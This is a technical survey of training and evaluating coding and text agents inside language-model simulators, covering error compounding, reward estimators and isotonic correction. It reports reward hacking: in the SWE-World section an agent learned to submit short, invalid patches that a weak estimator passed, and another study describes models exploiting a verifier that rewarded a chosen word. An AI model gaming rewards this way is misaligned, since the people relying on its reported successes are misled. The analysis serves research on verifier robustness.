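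At SciWorld's error rate and 30 steps, the transition term allows a loss of 6.1 out of a possible 30. At TextWorld's rate it allows a loss of 128, which is meaningless because the loss cannot exceed 30. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the standard proof, which counts more probability as diverging at every step, even after all of it has diverged. They instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the simulator and the real environment still agree, which is at least (1 − *ε_T*/2)^*t* after *t* steps. This correction lowers the largest possible loss to 5.4 for SciWorld and 26.6 for TextWorld.

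Most agent tasks give a single reward at the end, so an early error can reduce the total reward by no more than a late one. By the overlap argument, simulated and real success rates then differ by at most 1 − (1 − *ε_T*/2)^*H*. This limit is the multiplication rule again, and it grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. For SciWorld over 30 steps, it is 34 percentage points. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, likewise finds growth in proportion to the horizon when the total reward has a fixed ceiling, and considers this the best one can hope for in general.

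### Why many errors do no harm

The measured gaps in SciWorld were well below that limit. Across the seven agents, success averaged 45.4% in the real environment and 42.1% in the Qwen simulator. These averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, with the simulator's success rate 20 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13 points too high for GPT-4 Turbo. The typical gap, ignoring direction, was about 8.5 points.

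Theory and measurement differ most in TextWorld, where a ten-step attempt should be free of errors only 3% of the time, yet 92% as many attempts succeeded on replay as in the real environment. Many of the errors there are only differences in wording. In one example, the agent examines a locked door. The real game replies "it is what it is, a wooden door", and the simulator replies that the door looks well-built. Exact match counts this as a failure, but the agent unlocks the door next in both cases. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) avoided exact match because a tool can report the same state in several valid ways.

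Jiang's form of the simulation lemma explains why errors that nothing later depends on, like the unlogged cancellation time, do no harm. The error in the agent's expected reward is an average over the situations the agent visits, and each prediction error counts only as much as it changes the reward still to come. The bound of 34 points comes from assuming that every error turns a certain success into a certain failure, or the reverse.

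The multiplication rule also assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to come in groups. At 98.6% accuracy, a simulator averages 0.42 errors per 30-step attempt. If errors always came in runs of five, about 92% of attempts would contain none, instead of 65%, but the rest would contain several each. There is some evidence for such runs in Deshpande's study, where expert reviewers noticed that a simulator tended to keep returning tool errors once an earlier call had failed.

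Deshpande also measured drift directly, using simulators trained on 239,403 trajectories from nine environments. Some were ordinary language models, which write from left to right, and others were masked diffusion models, which start from a blanked-out reply and can fill in its words in any order. Between the first five steps and the steps after the 25th, the share of state checks that passed fell from 96.1% to 89.4% for the ordinary models and from 96.8% to 91.7% for the diffusion models. If each early failure were permanent and new ones kept arriving at the same rate, the ordinary models' pass rate would have dropped to roughly 70%. Drift in these environments was therefore much slower than simple multiplication suggests.

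Errors can build up much faster when the environment contains other people. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* tested predictions in Diplomacy, a strategy game whose players give their orders simultaneously. After only five steps of building on their own predictions, most models had exact-match scores near zero. The errors built up mainly because the models had to imagine what the other players would do, and fine-tuning reduced these errors.

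### When the agent leaves familiar ground

The simulation lemma depends on the simulator's largest error in any situation, but Li and colleagues measured accuracy on recorded attempts, and all their standard training data came from GPT-4o. An agent that behaves differently reaches situations that the simulator has rarely seen. In Jiang's analysis, the training error carries over to a new agent only if the data covers that agent's behaviour. If an agent meets some situations up to ten times as often as they occur in the data, the simulator's average error for that agent could be up to ten times the measured one. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second simulation lemma with an extra term for the gap between the agent's behaviour and that of whoever collected the data. It also explains why some researchers keep simulated attempts to fewer than ten steps.

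The ALFWorld simulator was 99.87% accurate on recorded actions. At that accuracy, errors over 50 steps should change an agent's success rate by at most 6 points. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 74.2% of tasks in the real environment and 62.6% in the simulator, a gap of nearly 12 points. Chance could account for part of the excess, but the rest probably arose because the simulator was less accurate on GPT-4 Turbo's actions.

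Li and colleagues attribute the low ratios of weak agents to the same cause. GPT-4o-mini often takes actions that do not help with the task, which leads it away from the paths in GPT-4o's data. To test this, they trained two SciWorld simulators, one on 4,000 attempts by GPT-4o and the other on 1,000 attempts from each of four agents (Qwen3-235B, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second, even though it was not among the four agents. That improvement appears to be 20 replayed successes instead of 12, out of 195 tasks, so it could partly be luck.

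With the broader mixture, the average ratio over the four agents absent from it rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but the ratio for one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Claude's fell from 0.87 to 0.75, even though the mixture included Claude's own attempts. Because the total was fixed at 4,000, each added agent also reduced the data from GPT-4o, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of having less GPT-4o data. The results still suggest that training data for a simulator meant for a weak agent should include a weak agent's mistakes.

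New surroundings caused fewer problems than new behaviour. In ALFWorld tasks, the Qwen simulator's ratio was 0.94 with rearranged rooms and 0.96 with rooms of an unfamiliar type. But the simulator receives a full list of each new room's contents, so these tests check whether it can apply familiar rules to a new list. They provide little evidence of how well a simulator would do if it had to guess the contents.

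The main problem in WebShop is that the simulator must guess the results of searches over a catalogue it cannot consult. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. They report this for only one agent, and the fix brings back the live search engine that the simulator was meant to replace. Still, the result traces most of the drift to the search step. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the general strategy as periodically tying a long simulation back to observed evidence. Developers can do the same for simulated scores by occasionally running the real test.

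A related WebShop experiment kept the whole history real and simulated just one step. Before an agent committed to a purchase, which ends the attempt, the simulator predicted whether the purchase would succeed. If it predicted failure, the agent went on shopping. With up to two checks per attempt, all seven agents improved, by 1.0 to 15.6 points. A simulator that drifts over whole episodes can therefore still be useful for predicting one step ahead. More checks did not always help. GPT-4 Turbo gained 15.6 points with two and 7.9 with fifty. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checking changes the conversation and pushes the agent into unfamiliar behaviour.

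### A thousand simulated attempts against a thousand real ones

Li and colleagues tested whether simulated episodes can replace real ones as training data. For each of SciWorld and WebShop, they collected 1,000 successful attempts from the real environment and 1,000 from the simulator. The same agent, a version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with reinforcement learning, produced all of them. They didn't use GPT-4o as the agent because the simulator had learned from GPT-4o's attempts and might have repeated them. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the real set, the simulated set, half of each, or both in full.

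In SciWorld, agents trained on simulated attempts did as well as those trained on real ones. Agents trained on both full sets did better than either group, but they had twice as many examples, so their advantage may come from quantity rather than from mixing real and simulated data. In WebShop, simulated data was about as effective as real data.

The result suggests that errors in a simulator do not necessarily ruin the demonstrations made inside it. But the test was undemanding, because the new agents learned to copy actions that the same competent agent had chosen in both sets. Much of what they learned therefore came from that agent rather than from the environment. Simulated attempts also counted as successes whenever the simulator flagged them as such. Li and colleagues did not report how many of the 1,000 would have succeeded on replay, so the number of false successes in the training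 data is unknown. This matters most in WebShop, where the simulator was least consistent.

The comparison also doesn't show that simulation reduced the amount of real interaction needed. The SciWorld simulator learned from 40,000 real attempts, and Li and colleagues found that accuracy in the structured environments levelled off at about 20,000. Using that many real attempts to replace 1,000 makes sense only if the simulator then produces far more data or is used in environments where no one collected any.

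Supervised fine-tuning also gives an agent little opportunity to exploit the simulator's faults, whereas reinforcement learning encourages reward hacking. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* cites earlier work on a similar fault in planning, "hallucinating value", in which a planner gives high ratings to attempts that would fail in reality. In TextWorld, the simulator passed every one of GPT-4o-mini's attempts. Good and bad attempts would therefore get the same reward, and an agent trained by GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

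Deshpande trained agents by reinforcement learning inside simulators, in three environments that the simulators had not seen in training, including ALFWorld and SciWorld. A model with 1.2 billion parameters went from 5.7% to 53.6% on ALFWorld. Agents trained with the diffusion simulator beat those trained with an ordinary one in all nine pairings of agent and environment, by 5.3 points on average. Greater fidelity may be part of the reason, since the diffusion simulator mentioned non-existent objects in 3.9% of turns, against 8.7% for the ordinary one. It also produced more varied replies, and fewer groups of attempts in which every attempt earned the same reward (34.6% against 47.3%). The agent learns nothing from such groups. Deshpande's data don't separate the effect of fewer errors from that of more variety.

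## Simulated code execution and test results

A simulator of a text world has to generate everything the agent sees. Less of a software project needs to be simulated, because a coding agent spends much of its time reading and editing files, which any computer can do exactly and with very little compute. Running the code takes more work, because each project needs its own container, a packaged copy of the libraries and tools it depends on, and many projects fail to build inside one. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) kept the files real and used language models only to predict the results of running the code.

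Each task starts from an issue on GitHub, usually a bug report. The agent submits a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The patch is correct if it makes the tests for the issue pass and breaks no test that passed before. Sun and colleagues did not use containers, so they could collect 16,550 new tasks from 3,763 projects without checking that each project would build. SWE-rebench, a public dataset that supplies containers, has about 6,500 tasks from 1,429 projects.

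### A real file system and two models

An ordinary sandbox program carries out every command that reads, searches or edits files. When the agent runs code, such as a script that reproduces the bug, a transition model writes what the program would have printed, any error messages, and the exit code, which shows whether the program finished normally. When the agent submits its patch, a reward estimator replaces the test run. It writes a report of which tests pass and fail, then gives a reward of 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise.

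SWE-World avoids the stuck seat count for everything the agent edits, because the files are the state and a real program stores them. An edit made at step 3 is still there at step 30. The transition model's prompt contains the agent's current patch but none of the model's earlier predictions, so one wrong prediction does not feed directly into the next. However, the transition model returns only text and an exit code. If a script would normally create a file, nothing in the design as Sun and colleagues describe it puts that file in the sandbox.

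Sun and colleagues collected training data by having two strong open models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, work on public tasks in real containers. Every command that ran code became an example for the transition model, and every finished attempt became one for the reward estimator. Failed attempts were as useful as successful ones because the aim was to predict both outcomes. The team balanced passes and failures in the estimator's data, then fine-tuned the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 26,000 transition examples and 21,000 reward examples.

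Many of these examples also included reasoning. A larger model received the input and the true result, then wrote a step-by-step argument that led to the result without revealing that the result had been provided. Another model discarded arguments that revealed this. The estimator learned to write such an argument before its verdict, which made a large difference.

### The correct patch in the simulator's prompt

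Both simulating models receive information that the agent does not. Their prompts include the reference patch, which is the fix that the project's developers accepted, and a short analysis of the bug, which GLM-4.6 wrote after reading the reference patch, the tests and the developers' discussion. This makes prediction much easier, because the models can check whether the agent's patch does the same thing as the reference patch, as instructed, instead of working out from source code alone what a large program will print.

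A simulator that is given the reference patch may include hints about the fix in its output. Suppose the right fix changes two files and the agent has changed only one. A real run might print a vague error, while the simulator might print one that names the other file. The agent would then solve the task with help that a real run would not provide, and a new agent trained on that attempt could learn to rely on such help.

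A simulator could also favour patches that resemble the reference over ones that solve the problem another way. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct patch for the plotting library matplotlib that was written differently from the reference. It passed the real tests, but an existing verifier model gave it 0.035 out of 1. If a simulator made the same mistake, an agent with a working fix would get results indicating that the bug was still there.

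Sun and colleagues did not test their models without the reference patch, so the size of any leak is unknown. Using the patch to train agents is reasonable, since real tests also depend on knowing the correct behaviour. The patch is a bigger problem for evaluation, because the transition model also had the reference patches for the benchmark tasks, but no reference patch exists when someone uses a coding agent on an unsolved bug.

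### What simulated output costs an agent

Sun and colleagues measured how the transition model's output affected the agent's results, but did not report how often that output was wrong. They used MiniMax-M2.1 as the agent in every run on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, and varied only the source of the program output. They checked every final patch with the real tests.

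| Source of program output | Tasks solved | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Real execution | 68.4% | – |
| Trained transition model, 72 billion parameters | 60.2% | 8.2 |
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 59.4% | 9.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted | 56.2% | 12.2 |
| Trained transition model, 32 billion parameters | 55.2% | 13.2 |

With the best simulated output, the agent solved 41 fewer of the 500 tasks than with real execution. That gap is well beyond chance, but the best simulator's 0.8-point lead over GLM-4.7 is only four tasks. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, repeated 78 coding-agent experiments three times each and found that scores typically varied by about 1.2 points (the median standard deviation) from run to run. Training a transition model on 26,000 examples thus gave little or no advantage over prompting a strong general model, unlike in the text worlds, where fine-tuning helped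 greatly. Sun and colleagues used the 32-billion-parameter model to generate their training data because it was faster, so the relevant loss there is 13.2 points.

These losses are hard to interpret without knowing how the agent would do with no program output. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran strong open models on the same benchmark without letting them execute code. MiniMax-M2.5 dropped from 80.2% to 69.5%, and two Qwen coding models lost 10.2 and 14.4 points. Zeng and colleagues gave four leading models a bare Linux system without the projects' libraries. These models lost 7.1 points on average across three benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 lost only 3 to 4.

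A loss of 8.2 points with simulated output is in the same range. The comparison is loose because the agents and rules differed, and because an agent that knows it can't run code will plan differently from one that trusts false output. Sun and colleagues also did not run MiniMax-M2.1 without any program output, so their results do not show that simulated output is better than none.

### Failed attempts that pass

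The reward estimator is easier to assess, since each verdict is either right or wrong. Sun and colleagues compared its verdicts with real test results on attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. The 72-billion-parameter version gave the right verdict on 77.0% of attempts (accuracy). Of the attempts it passed, 78.0% were correct (precision), and it passed 80.7% of all correct attempts (recall).

For training, an important number is the false-pass rate, the share of failed attempts that the estimator passes. Sun and colleagues do not report it, but it follows from the other three. Let *s* be the share of attempts that are correct, *r* the recall and *f* the false-pass rate. Then

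accuracy = *s* · *r* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)

precision = *s* · *r* / (*s* · *r* + (1 − *s*) · *f*)

Solving these equations gives *s* ≈ 0.55 and *f* ≈ 0.27, so slightly more than half of the test attempts were correct, and the estimator passed about 27% of the incorrect ones.

Precision depends on *s*, so it drops when fewer attempts are correct, even if the estimator's error rates stay the same. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 200 are correct. The estimator passes about 161 of the correct attempts, but also about 220 of the 800 failures. If a developer keeps every attempt that passes, only 42% of the training set is correct. The table gives the same calculation for all four estimators. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures, not measured.

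| Reward estimator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Failed attempts passed (calculated) | Correct share of kept attempts if 20% were correct (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted | 0.740 | 0.709 | 0.891 | 44% | 33% |
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.836 | 31% | 40% |
| Trained, 32 billion parameters | 0.754 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 27% | 42% |
| Trained, 72 billion parameters | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.807 | 27% | 42% |

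All four rows give an *s* of about 0.55, as they should if the models judged the same attempts. The calculation assumes the error rates stay the same for other agents and tasks, which may not hold. A weak agent's failures might be crude and easy to spot, or the estimator might do worse on projects unlike those it trained on.

Selecting attempts with either trained estimator multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by about 2.9 (*r* divided by *f*), which is enough when most attempts are already correct. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a public collection of 258,000 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a strong open model, of which 155,000 (60%) passed real tests. If Sun and colleagues' expert agents did equally well, just over four fifths of the attempts they kept were correct, and their final set of 5,700 would contain roughly 1,000 failures labelled as successes.

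### Why simulated attempts taught as well as real ones

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of these errors by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on two sets of 5,700 attempts. The same expert agents produced both sets, one in real containers and the other in SWE-World. The agent trained on real attempts solved 51.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and the one trained on simulated attempts solved 52.2%. Adding 3,600 real attempts to the simulated ones raised the score to 53.8%, though that agent was also trained on more data.

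The scores in Sun and colleagues' experiment come from small open models and are far from the state of the art, so the useful part is the comparison between the two training sets. The same base model scored 6.2% before training. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a public leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 solved 97.0% of the tasks as of September 2026, and Qwen 3.8 27B, which has only 27 billion parameters, solved 86.0%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on this benchmark because scores have levelled off near the top.

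The 0.8-point gap between them is four tasks, less than the usual variation between runs, so the result is a tie. That is still surprising, because the transition model used for the simulated set lowered a strong agent's score by 13.2 points and the estimator probably accepted many failures.

Masking explains part of this result, because it kept the new agent from learning to write the false program output. The same agents also chose the actions in both sets, as in the SciWorld and WebShop comparisons. In both sets here, they searched the project, read the relevant functions and edited the code in a real file system.

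Whether the attempts in a training set succeed may also matter little. Shen and colleagues had a model change a project, describe the change, and then try to reproduce it from the description alone. They scored the second attempt by the share of the original changed lines that it recovered. Models trained on sets with a strict threshold for this score did no better than those trained on sets with no threshold, at sizes up to 7,400 attempts. They suggest that even a failed attempt demonstrates useful skills, such as turning a request into an edit in the right place. However, the test for a difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.066), so a modest benefit from stricter checks remains possible.

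Other results suggest that checking does matter. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on attempts that agents had made without the projects' containers. Training on all 16,000 attempts gave 58.8% on SWE-bench Verified, no better than the 59.6% the model scored before this training. Training on the 4,000 that their verifier rated highest gave 60.6%, about the same as training on 4,000 attempts from real containers (60.0%). The benefit was clearer on a version of the benchmark with several programming languages, where the 4,000 highest-rated attempts raised the score from 41.3% to 47.7% and 4,000 chosen at random raised it to 44.3%.

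Their base model was already good at the task, so it could learn little from a mediocre demonstration, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B started at 6.2% and could learn from almost any competent attempt. This explanation is incomplete, though. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) trained the same Qwen model on attempts at terminal tasks, selected in two ways. At every training set size from 1,000 to 8,000, attempts that passed executable checks produced better agents than attempts that GPT-5.1 had judged successful without running anything.

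The simulated output may have contributed little to the training. Ludwig and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 300,000 attempts in which the expert never ran any code, and they did not check whether the patches worked. The resulting agent scored 54.5%, and training on a further 13,000 attempts with real execution raised its score to 60.8%. Their set was more than 50 times larger than the SWE-World set, so the 54.5% is not directly comparable with the SWE-World score. Still, an agent can learn a lot about fixing software from attempts that contain no program output, real or simulated.

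### Reinforcement learning and a collapse

The estimator's verdicts matter more in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues trained their fine-tuned agents further inside SWE-World, with four attempts per task and 32 tasks per update. The 32-billion-parameter agent improved from 52.0% to 55.0%, and a 4-billion-parameter agent improved from 25.6% to 30.0%.

The smaller agent improved even though about half of the attempts the estimator passed may have been incorrect. The estimator's error rates imply this proportion if the agent was initially correct on about a quarter of its training attempts, as it was on the benchmark.

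In a second run, Sun and colleagues used a worse estimator, which gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about step 20, the agent's attempts became much shorter because it had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the estimator marked as correct. This is reward hacking, but it did not depend on flawed tests, since no tests ran.

The estimator was much more accurate with reasoning. When each version was trained on 4,000 examples, the one with reasoning scored 0.712 and the one without it scored 0.578. If the test set was the one behind the main results, where about 55% of attempts were correct, the version without reasoning was barely better than an estimator that passed every attempt, which would have scored 0.55.

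Adding reasoning to the transition model raised the fixed agent's score only from 55.2% to 56.0%, which is within the usual variation between runs. Errors in program output and errors in the final verdict evidently have different effects.

### Why wrong verdicts do more damage than wrong output

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent can do about each error. If a script's simulated output is slightly wrong, the agent can still understand it, keep exploring and correct itself later. The file system is real, so the agent can reread the code whenever the output looks odd. A false error message may waste several steps or even make the agent fail the task, but as long as the final verdict is right, the training update still makes a failed attempt less probable.

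The agent cannot correct an error in the verdict because the verdict comes after its last action. A single 0 or 1 determines the update for an attempt of up to 150 turns. An error also changes the advantages of the other attempts in its group of four, because Sun and colleagues subtract from each reward the average reward of the other three. If one attempt is correct and three are not, accurate rewards give the correct attempt an advantage of +1 and the others −0.33 each. If the estimator wrongly passes one of the failures, that attempt and the correct one both get +0.67, and the update reinforces them equally.

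The 32-billion-parameter estimator supplied the rewards in training. At its error rates, and if its errors are independent, it would pass at least one of the three failed attempts in about 60% of such groups, and only the correct attempt in about 31%.

Errors like these do not stop learning if they are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that, with random errors, the average gap in advantage between correct and incorrect attempts is

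*J* / *σ*, where *J* = true-pass rate − false-pass rate

and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as *J* is positive, correct attempts gain on incorrect ones, only more slowly. For the 32-billion-parameter estimator, *J* is about 0.77 − 0.27 = 0.50, which helps explain why the 4-billion-parameter agent still improved. Experiments with artificial errors agree. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best average test score was 0.892 when 5% of verdicts were wrong in each direction, and 0.869 when 30% were. It fell to 0.781 only when half of the verdicts were wrong in each direction, at which point the reward carries no information.

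A learned estimator's errors are unlikely to be random, however, because they depend on the contents of the patch, which the agent chooses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied systematic verifier errors on arithmetic problems, where the right answer can always be computed. When the verifier wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model learned to avoid the format and caught up later. When the verifier wrongly accepted answers that were merely close, nearly every wrong answer passed by about step 50. This left the model almost nothing to learn from, and its accuracy levelled off too low.

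The worst case came from a verifier that passed any answer containing a chosen word. With one word, the model added it to otherwise normal solutions, and learning stalled. With another, the model picked up a way of answering that went with the word, writing code-like text and making up the result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how common the rewarded habit was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct or wrong answers.

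The SWE-World collapse fits this account, since submitting a short, invalid patch is easy to learn and incompatible with fixing the bug. Egashira and colleagues also found that a verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted the results of training. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. An estimator's accuracy on a fixed set of attempts may therefore poorly predict how it will behave once an agent starts to adapt to it, unless occasional real tests correct the reward during training.

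Real tests also pass some faulty code, because few test suites catch every bug. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that the share of false passes stayed flat or fell as models trained against incomplete but real tests. Incomplete tests still run the program, so a patch that does nothing useful will usually fail them, but an estimator that only reads the patch could pass it.

### Choosing the best attempt and scoring them all

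Sun and colleagues also used their estimator to choose among finished attempts. The 32-billion-parameter agent tried each benchmark task eight times, and the estimator judged each attempt three times and picked the one with the highest average score. This raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%, while selecting with two earlier verifier models gave 59.4% and 59.6%. The comparison favours SWE-World, because its estimator's prompt includes the reference patch and the hidden tests. The attempts also ran on simulated program output. Because 55.0% is also the agent's headline score, that score may come from attempts in which the output was supplied by a model that had read the correct fix.

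Even a fair result of this kind would be weak evidence of how well a model works in reinforcement learning. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models that were almost equally good at choosing the best attempt, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used to supply rewards, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse. Choosing well only requires ranking a correct attempt first, but reinforcement learning scores every attempt, so the model also has to separate good attempts from bad ones throughout the range. Shum and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The two models' AUCs differed by 0.095, and the better model's scores also matched real success rates about three times as closely.

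Zeng and colleagues trained the same agent with three sources of reward: real tests, a verifier with an AUC of 0.667 on SWE-bench Verified, and their own verifier, which searches the project's files for evidence before it decides and has an AUC of 0.810. The agent started at 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified. It stayed at 60.6% with the weaker verifier and reached 62.0% with the stronger one and 62.4% with real tests. These differences are close to the normal variation between runs, but the order was the same on all three benchmarks they used.

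## Predicted experiment scores as training rewards

SWE-World's reward estimator returns a pass or a fail. Machine-learning contests have finer scores, and each score takes more computation to obtain, because an attempt is a program that has to train a model before it can be graded. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), at the University of Illinois and Amazon, replaced most of these runs with a language model's predictions. They call the method World Model RL (WMRL) in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, published in August. They also derived how errors in predicted scores affect training, and used a small number of real runs to correct those errors.

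The agents work on past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An agent has up to four turns to write and improve a program that trains a model and saves its predictions. The agent's score is the percentile those predictions reach on the contest's leaderboard, scaled from 0 to 1. Each training step covers eight groups of eight attempts, so it can need up to 256 runs, each of which may take 20 minutes on a GPU.

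The predictor is a frozen copy of the model that the agent started from, Qwen3.5 with 4 or 9 billion parameters. It reads the program and answers eight separate questions, such as whether the libraries exist, whether the files and columns match the dataset, and whether the program would finish in time. A predicted crash caps the score. Otherwise, the predictor's answer to a question about the solution's quality sets the score. The predictor also writes the error message that the agent reads before its next turn. It is instructed to let a program through unless it can point to a definite error.

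### What bias does inside a group

Yang and colleagues split each predicted score into three parts:

*r̂* = *r* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *r* is the score from a real run, *ξ* is the noise, and the bias *b* is the error left after averaging many predictions for the same attempt.

WMRL uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantage *A_i* is the attempt's score minus its group's average. For a group of *n* attempts, the update is

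*ĝ* = (1/*n*) Σ *A_i* · *s_i*

where *s_i* is the direction of change in the agent's parameters that makes attempt *i* more probable. With predicted scores, the advantage becomes

*Â_i* = *A_i* + (*b_i* − *b̄*) + (*ξ_i* − *ξ̄*)

where the bars mark group averages. Only differences in bias between attempts in the same group reach the agent. The table shows this for four solutions, ignoring noise.

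| Case | Scores of solutions 1 to 4 | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Real runs | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.3, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3 |
| Every score 0.1 too high | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | −0.3, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3 |
| Only solution 2 too high, by 0.3 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.375, +0.125, +0.025, +0.225 |
| The same, after a monotone correction | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | −0.3, 0, 0, +0.3 |

Adding 0.1 to every score does not change the update. Adding 0.3 to only the second solution's score puts it above the third, which is actually better. The update should make the second solution less probable, but instead it reinforces that solution five times as strongly as the third.

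### Why more training does not remove the bias

Let *J* be the agent's expected real score, *J*\* the best achievable one and *Δ₀* the gap between them at the start. If the agent trains only on predicted scores, then after *T* updates of step size *γ* the remaining gap is on average at most

(1 − *γμ*/4)^*T* · *Δ₀* + (32*M*²/*μ*) · *B*² + (4*Lγ*/*μ*) · *V*_WM

*B* is the largest bias on any attempt, and *M* is the largest possible length of *s_i*. *L* limits how quickly the slope of *J* can change, and *μ* measures how steep *J* must be wherever the agent has not reached the best score. *V*_WM is the variance of an update computed from one group of predicted scores.

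The first term shrinks by the same factor at every update, so enough training makes it negligible. The last term comes from randomness and contains *γ*, so smaller steps reduce it but slow progress. The variance *V*_WM equals *V_E* + 4*M*²*σ*²/*n*, where *V_E* is the variance with real scores and *σ* is the largest standard deviation of the noise. Larger groups therefore also reduce the effect of the noise.

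The middle term contains neither *T* nor *γ*. Bias adds an error of up to 2*MB* to every update, and this error does not average out. Far from the best score, the slope of *J* is larger than the error, so the agent still improves. The slope flattens closer to the best score, and once it is no larger than the error, the update may point in any direction. By the assumption behind *μ*, the gap to the best score at that point is at most about 2*M*²*B*²/*μ*. The full proof uses looser steps, which raise the constant from 2 to 32.

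The bound shows which errors matter, but it is too loose to estimate how much they harm training. Real scores lie between 0 and 1, so the slope of *J* cannot exceed *M*, and *M*²/*μ* is therefore at least 2*Δ₀*. The bias term is then at least 64 · *B*² · *Δ₀*, which is at least as large as the gap at the start of training once *B* reaches 1/8. A single crashing program with a predicted score of 0.125 would be enough. The bound also counts constant errors, which do no harm, as Yang and colleagues note in their proofs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about picking the best of several outputs, where adding a constant to every score cannot change the choice.

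### Correcting predictions with a few real runs

In about 10% of the groups, called anchor groups, WMRL also runs the programs and uses their real scores as training rewards. It uses the pairs of predicted and real scores from these groups to correct the predictions in the other groups.

Isotonic regression corrects for bias by fitting the curve that best maps predicted scores to real ones and never falls. In the example, the real scores in order of predicted score are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The curve cannot go down from 0.6 to 0.4, so it gives both solutions the average, 0.5. This removes the undeserved advantage of the solution with a real score of 0.4, but it cannot restore the correct order, because a curve that never falls must score a solution predicted at 0.7 at least as high as one predicted at 0.6.

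Even the tie is a favourable case, because the curve was fitted to the same four solutions it adjusts. WMRL fits the curve on anchor groups and applies it to other groups. If most programs with a predicted score of 0.7 actually score about 0.7, the curve leaves the overrated solution's predicted score almost unchanged and the reversal remains.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless prove that the bias term shrinks towards zero as real results accumulate, and conclude that WMRL "converges to the same optimum as training with real execution". Their proof requires that the average predicted score depend only on the real score and never fall as the real score rises (Appendix B.3). The example violates the second requirement, since the prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.6 as the real score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The first requirement excludes a predictor that overrates one type of solution, such as large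 neural networks, because two solutions with equal real scores must get equal predictions on average. So the theorem covers only predictors that rank solutions correctly on average but get the distances between them wrong.

The proof also requires that the predictor never give two different real scores the same average prediction, and that every possible real score keep appearing among the anchor results. WMRL starts correcting after 200 pairs (about 25 steps at one anchor group per step), which is too few to cover the roughly 1,000 possible percentiles on a leaderboard of 1,000 teams. The proof also analyses a slightly different curve, fitted from real to predicted scores and then inverted. Training fits the curve directly from predicted to real scores, which pulls noisy scores towards the middle.

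The second correction deals with noise by giving anchor groups more weight in the update:

*ρ* = 1 + (current error / error at the end of a warm-up period)

Both errors are mean squared differences between corrected and real scores, relative to the spread of real scores within a group. If predictions get worse, *ρ* rises and real runs get more weight. Yang and colleagues describe this as an automatic fallback to ordinary training on real runs, but they cap *ρ* at 4 for stability. With one anchor group among eight, real runs have 12.5% of the total weight at *ρ* = 1, 22% at *ρ* = 2 and 36% at the cap, so predicted groups always keep at least 64%. The formula also measures the change in prediction error rather than its size, so *ρ* is 2 at the end of the warm-up whether the predictor is good or bad.

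Isotonic regression provides a more complete fallback. If predicted scores are unrelated to real ones, or rank them backwards, the best-fitting non-decreasing curve is flat. Every attempt in a predicted group then gets the same score, all advantages are zero, and the agent learns only from the anchor groups. This protection is limited because WMRL fits one curve to pairs from all contests. A predictor that can tell easy contests from hard ones would produce a rising curve even if it could not rank two attempts at the same contest.

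### What the corrections were worth

Yang and colleagues tested the trained agents on 14 unseen contests from MLE-Dojo, a collection of Kaggle contests with automatic grading, and on 60 tasks from a similar benchmark, DSBench. The scores are leaderboard percentiles. They give no GPU-hours for the partly corrected mixtures, but those runs used as many real results as the full method.

| Source of training scores | 4B, MLE-Dojo | 4B, DSBench | 4B, GPU-hours | 9B, MLE-Dojo | 9B, DSBench | 9B, GPU-hours |
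|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
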